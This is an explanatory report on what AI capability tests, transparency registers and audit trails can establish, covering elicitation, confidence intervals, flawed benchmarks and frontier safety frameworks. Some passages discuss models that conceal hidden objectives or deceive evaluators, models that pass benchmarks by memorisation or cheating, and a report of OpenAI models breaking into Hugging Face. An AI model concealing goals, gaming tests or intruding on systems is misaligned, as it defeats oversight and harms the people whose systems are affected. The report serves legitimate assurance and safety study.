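# What pre-deployment evaluation, transparency records and audit trails can each establish about AI systems

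## What assurance means and what can count as evidence

AI assurance is the practice of giving someone outside a project good enough evidence to rely on a claim about an AI system. The outsider may be a customer, a regulator, an insurer or a person whose income depends on the system's output, and usually cannot inspect the system directly. A UK government guide, as summarised by the trade association techUK (2024), describes assurance as measuring something about a system or organisation, evaluating it and communicating the result. For AI, most of the evidence comes from three sources: tests that developers and outsiders run before release, published descriptions of a system and its use, and logs of what the system did. *Mind the Gap*, a Stanford paper, finds that some assurance methods are already workable for narrow applications, but that those for systems built on large language models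 (the text-trained models behind chatbots) are still at an early stage.

In this report, a claim is a specific statement about a system that evidence could support or undermine. An example is "The system flags men and women with otherwise identical applications at rates within one percentage point of each other", which someone can check by submitting such applications and counting the flags. "The system is fair" is too vague to count as a claim. Evidence is anything that makes a claim more or less credible, such as a test score, a training record, a staff interview or a log.

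*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. A long evaluation full of scores may therefore verify no claim. *AI System Evaluations* (US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 2024) says that audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls that govern it.

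### Three questions about one system

An invented example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A government benefits department uses an assistant that reads applications and flags some of them for review by a human caseworker. The department built the assistant on a commercial language model. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the department, which puts it to use, is the deployer. (Benefits offices call applications "claims"; to avoid confusion they are "applications" here.) An outsider might ask:

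1. Could the underlying model do serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into a computer network?
2. Is the department using it, and for what?
3. What did it do to one claimant's file on one day?

Ordinary use provides almost no evidence on the network question. Caseworkers never ask the assistant to attack anything, so a year of their logs would contain nothing relevant. The question has to be tested deliberately, with a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when testers push it, and perhaps a propensity evaluation, which measures what it tends to do when it has a choice.

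The department has to state whether it uses the model and for what purpose, typically in a transparency register, which is a public list of algorithmic systems with a standard entry for each. Pre-release testers could not have known who would later buy the model. The developer's system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that it publishes with a model, describes the product but not the department's reasons for buying it.

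The claimant is asking about a single event. She wants to know whether the assistant flagged her file on 3 March, what text it was given, and whether the caseworker overruled it. To find out, she needs an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of the system's inputs, actions and outputs, and some reason to think that nobody has altered it since. Test results and a register entry can't answer her question, because a test can at best show how often the system behaves in a certain way, and a register entry describes what the system is for.

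### Showing presence and showing absence

It is easier to show that an AI system has a capability than to show that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains this in terms of bounds. When a model completes a task, the result sets a lower bound on what it can do, although how far the skill carries over from the test to the real world remains uncertain. A failure does not set an upper bound, because the testers' elicitation (their prompting, tools, training and computing budget) may not have brought out the model's best performance.

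Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity in which a model's first score was far below what it could do. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common memory flaw in software. Project Naptime later gave the same model new scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools and a way of working). The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

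If a team hired to attack an AI system looks for a capability and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the capability is absent. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) cites Carl Sagan's line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which goes too far if taken strictly. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the team was to find the capability if it was there. Call that chance *e*, and suppose that before the search the capability was as likely to be present as not. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that it is present is (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), which is about 9% if *e* is 0.9 and 44% if *e* is 0.2. But nobody knows *e*, because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, there is no principled method for telling whether testers have elicited the best a model can do.

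Developers can partly get around this problem in two ways. The first is to leave a wide safety margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) holds that arguing a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm is conservative only when the model falls far short of the dangerous level, since better scaffolding may arrive after release. Its example is GPT-2, an early, weak model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That margin narrows as models improve. The second is to make a narrower claim, such as that criminals cannot misuse the model. To support this claim, testers only need to be better than criminals at finding what the model can do, and a developer can give testers an advantage by providing a version without safety training. This approach works only as long as no one can steal the model. It does not help with a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester found.

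Registers and logs are lopsided in the same way. An entry in the register is good evidence that the department uses the assistant, but a missing entry may mean only that nobody filed one. A reader can conclude that something didn't happen because it isn't in the record only if the record is complete, meaning that it contains everything it should.

### How far inside an assessor can look

Assessors differ in what they may see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts their access into categories adapted from software testing. Three terms recur in these categories. Weights are the numbers that make up a model and that training adjusts. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while handling an input. Gradients measure how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly.

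| Access | What the assessor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Standard test sets; attacks by hand or by automated trial and error |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Some inner values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those values |
| Full weights (white-box) | Weights, activations, gradients, further training | Stronger attacks; study of internal mechanisms; retraining to expose dormant abilities |
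| Documents (outside-the-box) | Methods, code, training data, deployment details, internal results | Checks on data and method; better-aimed tests |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats outputs-only access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. An assessor in the benefits case could submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compare whether each is flagged. The same test would still run if the developer switched to a model of a different design. But there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and Casper and colleagues warn that typical test sets miss rare failures. The assessor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so if the assistant refuses a dangerous request, the assessor cannot tell whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it.

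Access to documents is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. An assessor may have all the weights and still know nothing about the training data, or may read all the documentation without having seen the model do anything. An intermediate arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, lets the assessor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. This partly addresses developers' worry that deep access will leak trade secrets.

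Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that access to the model, information about it and time to work are separate things, and an assessor can have plenty of one and little of another. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outputs-only access also varies widely. It can include the model's written reasoning or a version that never refuses, and both help testers tell a refusal from a real inability. A statement that an independent party tested a model therefore means little until the reader knows what that party could see and for how long.

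### Who vouches for the record

The developer knows the most about the model but also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. The deployer has a similar conflict of interest. Only the benefits department can state why it bought the assistant and what its caseworkers do with a flag, but its managers want those decisions and practices to seem sensible.

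A paid outsider removes some of this conflict, but not all of it, since the fee often comes from the company under examination. Some who sent comments to the NTIA warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. How much an outsider's word is worth also depends on what the outsider had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade this in four AI Assurance Levels:

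- AAL-1, a review of one system over weeks or a few months, can catch dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests. Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value.
- AAL-2 takes months. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, though not sophisticated fraud.
- AAL-3 gives auditors full access over several years, enough to detect most concealment.
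- AAL-4 aims to hold up even against a company determined to deceive.

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for the most capable systems, at a very rough cost of $300,000 to $600,000, and judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being. An outside audit at the recommended baseline thus protects against honest error much better than against lies. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which is worth bearing in mind when they call for more of them.)

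The state can compel disclosure by law and draw on classified knowledge of threats. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. In the benefits example, though, the state is the deployer, so a minister who vouches for the department's assistant is endorsing the government's own work.

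Some assurance can be done without an outside assessor. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts developers themselves among those who can conduct it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, said in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) that independence is essential when someone certifies that a system meets a fixed standard, but optional when an organisation is asking open-endedly what might go wrong. The department can assess the likely effects of its assistant in-house, but if it tells claimants that the assistant meets an anti-discrimination standard, someone outside the department should have checked.

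### Which claims behaviour can support

Most of the evidence now offered about AI models is behavioural, meaning that testers observe what a model does and infer what it is like. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in their May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that laws and policies increasingly rely on this evidence for claims it cannot support. They sort claims as follows, where "mechanistic" evidence means evidence from the model's internal workings.

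| Type of claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness within set bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of hidden objectives | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. A model that conceals such a goal whenever it is tested leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had one, so evaluators cannot use the record to tell them apart. In the terms of the search above, *e* is zero and the odds stay even. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproducibly check the claim under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

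The argument is conclusive only for a model that hides perfectly. A model that recognised most tests but not all would sometimes reveal itself, so a long clean record is some evidence, though not proof. Seth and Sankarapu allow for this, since they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without looking inside the model. The table also omits the claim needed to answer the network question, that a dangerous capability is absent. They accept behavioural evidence for "narrow capability bounds" and reject it for "bounded catastrophic capability", but don't clearly separate the two, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would deny that tests can set any upper bound.

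Having what the last column lists as "needed" may also not be enough. In one result that Seth and Sankarapu cite, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed access to the model's internals, which independent assessors rarely get, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are too immature to close the gap alone.

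They also rated 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks on whether outsiders could check the claims involved, and found none where outsiders could check all of them. The ratings are their own judgements, which they describe as partly normative. They say they compared only four of the 21 with the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. The table of claim types depends on the argument about the model that hides, not on these ratings.

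## What a capability test measures

Testers cannot let a model attack a real company to see whether the attack would succeed, so they build a task that stands in for the attack, run the model on it and infer from the result what the model could do elsewhere. The result depends on the model, the task and how the testers ran it.

### The steps of a test run

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced that month. The results are in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The work went roughly in this order, as it does in most capability tests:

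1. Choose the harm. AISI was concerned with attacks on company networks that have many stages and take human professionals days.
2. Build tasks that stand in for it. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It also has a set of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, but each of those tests one skill in isolation.
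3. Elicit. AISI told the model to attack, gave it network access and let each attempt run to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes).
4. Run repeatedly. The same model can do well on one attempt and badly on the next, so AISI made ten attempts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which covers a different set of simulated networks, lists high run-to-run variance among the weaknesses of current systems.
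5. Score. AISI counted the steps completed and noted whether the model reached the end. Software can check a captured flag or a finished step, whereas free-text answers need a human grader or a second model acting as judge.
6. Report. Mythos Preview finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A report of a capability test is useful only if it includes the testers' choices, such as the token budget, the tools and what counted as finishing. Without these details, a reader can learn little from a score of "3 out of 10".

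### What a pass and a failure prove

The three completed attacks show that Mythos Preview can take over a network like this one under the conditions of the test, and later failures would not change that. Those conditions favoured the attacker, because the model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. It says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

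The seven incomplete attempts prove much less. Each shows only that the model did not reach the end on that attempt, with these tools and this budget. Barnett and Thiergart's point about bounds applies to each run, since the model might have failed because it lacks the skill, or because it made an early mistake or ran out of tokens.

AISI had a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", built around operational technology (the computers that run industrial machinery). Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure gave little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint may have gained the ability after April, so its success does not show that the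 earlier one already had it. Still, a reader who had treated the April failure as a limit on "Mythos Preview" would have been wrong by May.

A pass can mislead too. It proves the capability only if the model did what the task was meant to require. A model can also pass by recalling the answer from its training data, cheating, or submitting incomplete work that the scorer accepts.

### Three successes in ten attempts

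If the model has the same chance of finishing The Last Ones on every attempt, three successes in ten suggest that chance is 30%, but ten attempts are a small sample. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. The lower limit is the chance at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the chance at which three or fewer would be equally rare.

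Evaluators who report error bars at all usually use a quicker formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed proportion and *n* the number of attempts. Here it gives 2% to 58%. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on smaller ones by simulating evaluations whose true values they knew. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every question, the interval shrinks to zero width, which implies that the model can never succeed, even if it was asked only ten questions.

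Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a different approximation that gives 11% to 60% here. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary, but for someone worried about harm, an interval that is too wide is probably better than one that is too narrow.

How much the width of the interval matters depends on the question. An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. A result of 3 out of 10 is therefore fairly clear evidence that a patient attacker could succeed, but it is nearly useless for judging whether a new version is better than the old one. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts,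 twice as many, but if both versions had the same underlying chance of about 45%, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still appear about 26% of the time. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

### When nothing goes wrong

Testers often look for something they hope not to find. Suppose the benefits department wants to know how often its assistant puts one claimant's details into another's file. Testers run the assistant *n* times and see no such leak.

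If the true rate of leaks is *p*, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Claim they support | Leaks a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
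|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

At a million uses a day, a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 means a hundred leaks every day. A system with that rate would still show no leaks in 97% of 300-run tests. The cost of a larger test depends on the task. A short question to the assistant costs very little, but the long hacking runs in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cost around $10 each on average, so 30,000 of them would cost about $300,000.

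Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, gives the rule of three for trials in which no patient was harmed, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These questions also apply to AI tests. If the department's testers search only for leaked names, they will miss a leaked diagnosis, and the rule will give them a reassuringly low limit that covers only leaked names. The rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the assistant will receive in use.

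### Related tasks

These calculations assume that every run is independent, which is rarely true. Suppose the testers write 30 benefit applications and reword each one ten times to reach 300 runs. If all ten versions of an application always turn out the same way, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%. With real data, the limit would fall between those figures, depending on how alike the versions are.

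Ordinary scores can also look more precise than they are when related questions are treated as independent. Suppose a model gets half the answers right on a test with 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages of text. If the questions are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. But if the model always gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, the margin is about 22 points. Evaluators can correct for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group and so widen the margin when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. But Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected margins were unreliable on small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly.

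The Last Ones is an extreme case because it is a single network. The interval of 7% to 65% accounts only for chance variation across the ten attempts. A different network that seemed equally hard might have suited the model better or worse, and more attempts on the same network would not reduce that uncertainty.

### How far elicitation moves the score

The token budget alone can decide the result. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 20 million tokens, the same Mythos Preview model would have succeeded in 0 out of 10 attempts.

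This sensitivity to the token budget is fairly new. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that older models soon stopped benefiting from longer runs, while models released since November 2025 could benefit from 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

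AISI also expresses capability as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured in a skilled human's time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models on hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The apparent speed of progress changed as well. Over the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. (The human times are themselves soft. AISI's paper on The Last Ones put an expert's time at 14 hours, and its later write-up of the Mythos Preview test put it at 20.)

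Results outside hacking are mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five other benchmarks and allowed far more inference compute than usual on some of them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tried | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
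| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages with a wide spread, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small mostly because the comparison starts from the large token budgets evaluators already allow on those tests. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two by about 25%. But on HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped even from a low starting point. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

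McFadyen and colleagues also varied the feedback a model received after submitting an answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly added 9.3 points when it got no feedback and 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right. Which figure is more relevant depends on the task. Someone attacking a network finds out at once whether an exploit worked, so a hacking test with feedback is realistic, but someone asking for advice on a laboratory procedure may not learn for days that the advice was bad. These scores gave credit if any submission was right, and counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the benchmarks.

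The effect of tools and scaffolding, which sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in Project Naptime, is harder to separate from the model's own ability. AISI's long runs depended on a tool that summarises earlier work so that the model can continue past the limit on how much text it can take in at once. AISI says it cannot determine precisely how much of the performance came from its scaffold and how much came from the models.

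Good elicitation also takes time, which outside testers often lack. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

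One partial remedy is to publish the whole curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound. If it has gone flat, more tokens alone would add little, though better tools might still raise the score. Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. That figure falls as longer attempts begin to succeed, then rises once extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway.

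### Whether the task stands for the harm

A score can be precise and well elicited but still measure the wrong thing, which evaluators call a problem of validity. The problem is clearest in biology, where many tests consist of written questions, but the feared harm is that a novice uses a chatbot to produce a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which suggests that a novice with such a model would have something like an expert at hand.

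Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants got objectives but no protocols. They had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind that biologists commonly use as a tool. Together, these tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance.

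Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial therefore did not show either that the models helped novices finish or that they were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also signs of some benefit. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and its members got further through almost every stage of the work. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models more than doubling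 a novice's chances.

Even so, the result is far from what the written tests would suggest. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts write the questions in those tests, using technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Some of the skill is also manual and visual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The second explanation is that the participants were poor at drawing out what the models could do, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture. If so, more practised users would have done better. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues rightly warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

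The gap between test and harm is smaller for hacking, because the model does roughly the same thing in the test as it would in an attack. The main difference is that the test has no defenders. AISI plans to use simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time response, partly because models are getting too good at attacking undefended networks for those tests to show differences between them.

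### Errors in the test itself

Sometimes individual questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, each taken from a real bug report in a public project. A model writes a fix, which then passes or fails hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and AI developers came to quote scores on it at nearly every major release.

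OpenAI re-examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct fix under any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not specify.

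The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the test could explain much of what looked like a limit on the models. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to the software's later release notes, which contained a detail the hidden test required. OpenAI probed three models for such knowledge, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Because flawed tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, nobody can work out the true score from the total.

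OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline with a human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

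Some of the broken tasks had tests that passed incomplete fixes, a flaw the engineers found more than twice as often as the pipeline did. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. The flaws may also help explain why larger token budgets added so little on this benchmark in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, since tests that reject correct answers will still reject them when the model uses more tokens.

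## How test results become threshold decisions

Developers of the most capable AI models write rules in advance for how they will act on test results. These rules set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies.

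### The parts of a threshold rule

A complete rule has six parts. In the cybersecurity rule of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they are as follows:

1. A harm. OpenAI covers only "severe" harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. A capability level. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.
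3. An indicator test. OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for the real capability and fixes in advance the score that counts as a warning.
4. A safety margin. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available, and treats the result as a lower bound.
5. A trigger for retesting. A new frontier model sets one off, as does a significant change to an existing model's release, such as publishing its weights.
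6. A required response. High calls for safeguards before release. Critical calls for safeguards during development as well, and for a halt until OpenAI has specified what they should be.

The margin and the retesting schedule depend on each other. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds in the margin through "alert thresholds", which should trigger an alert if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Suppose the dangerous level corresponds to 80% on some test, scores rise five points a month, and the company runs a full assessment every four months. The alert threshold must then be 60% or lower. If progress doubles to ten points a month, the company must either lower the threshold to 40% or assess every two months. Google DeepMind says it may adjust either the threshold or the schedule.

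Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency) between a tested model and the threshold, with new tests at every fourfold increase. A model with that buffer could grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) concedes in its log of policy updates that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and it dropped the figure in October 2024.

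### Three frameworks compared

The third policy in the table is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
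| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| On what evidence | A report built on automated tests, with deeper studies if the advisers ask for them | A Risk Report every three to six months, built on argument as well as tests | Early-warning tests and expert judgement |
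| What must follow | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Planned protections and a published risk assessment; delay only in certain competitive situations | A safety case before external release |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a "critical" level. It also has a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe.

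Insiders make the decision at all three companies, though Anthropic comes closest to an exception. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of its directors, must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. A commentary on the Google DeepMind text, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

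The companies also set thresholds for different capabilities. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, which was the subject of OpenAI's most consequential decisions in 2026. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which OpenAI left out of its framework in 2025.

The companies also disagree about what a developer may do with a dangerous model it has not released. OpenAI restricts the development of models with Critical status. Google DeepMind requires developers to secure the weights of a model that could help attackers, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for external release.

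### Reached, not reached, cannot be ruled out

Test results are often inconclusive, so a developer can give one of three verdicts on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. "Reached" requires positive evidence, and one convincing demonstration may be enough. "Not reached" requires an argument that the testers would have found the capability if the model had it. "Cannot be ruled out" means that this argument has a gap. If the developer then acts as though the model had crossed the threshold, anyone who wants to relax the safeguards has the burden of proof.

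The reason for acting on a doubt is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *L* the loss from releasing it without safeguards if it does, and *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, adding them is the better bet whenever

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

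If the loss is 20 times the cost, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The earlier search, which had a 90% chance of success but found nothing, left a 9% probability, so by this rule the developer should add the safeguards. Starting from even odds, the search would need a better than 95% chance of success before an empty result justified leaving them off. None of the three frameworks gives a probability at which a threshold counts as reached, so each company makes this trade-off by judgement.

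The companies also have different defaults. If a model stays below the warning score on OpenAI's automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend nothing further, so the decision depends heavily on the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Google DeepMind defines a model as reaching the "stealth and situational awareness" level when the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

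A developer can give a formal verdict of "not reached" but respond more as if the verdict were "cannot be ruled out". On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

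### OpenAI's decisions on hacking

OpenAI used the middle verdict twice in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model met the definition. The second use had higher stakes because it concerned the Critical threshold, which the framework links to a halt in development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools), including during training.

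OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The threshold was part of the reason, but the company was also tightening its controls because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July.

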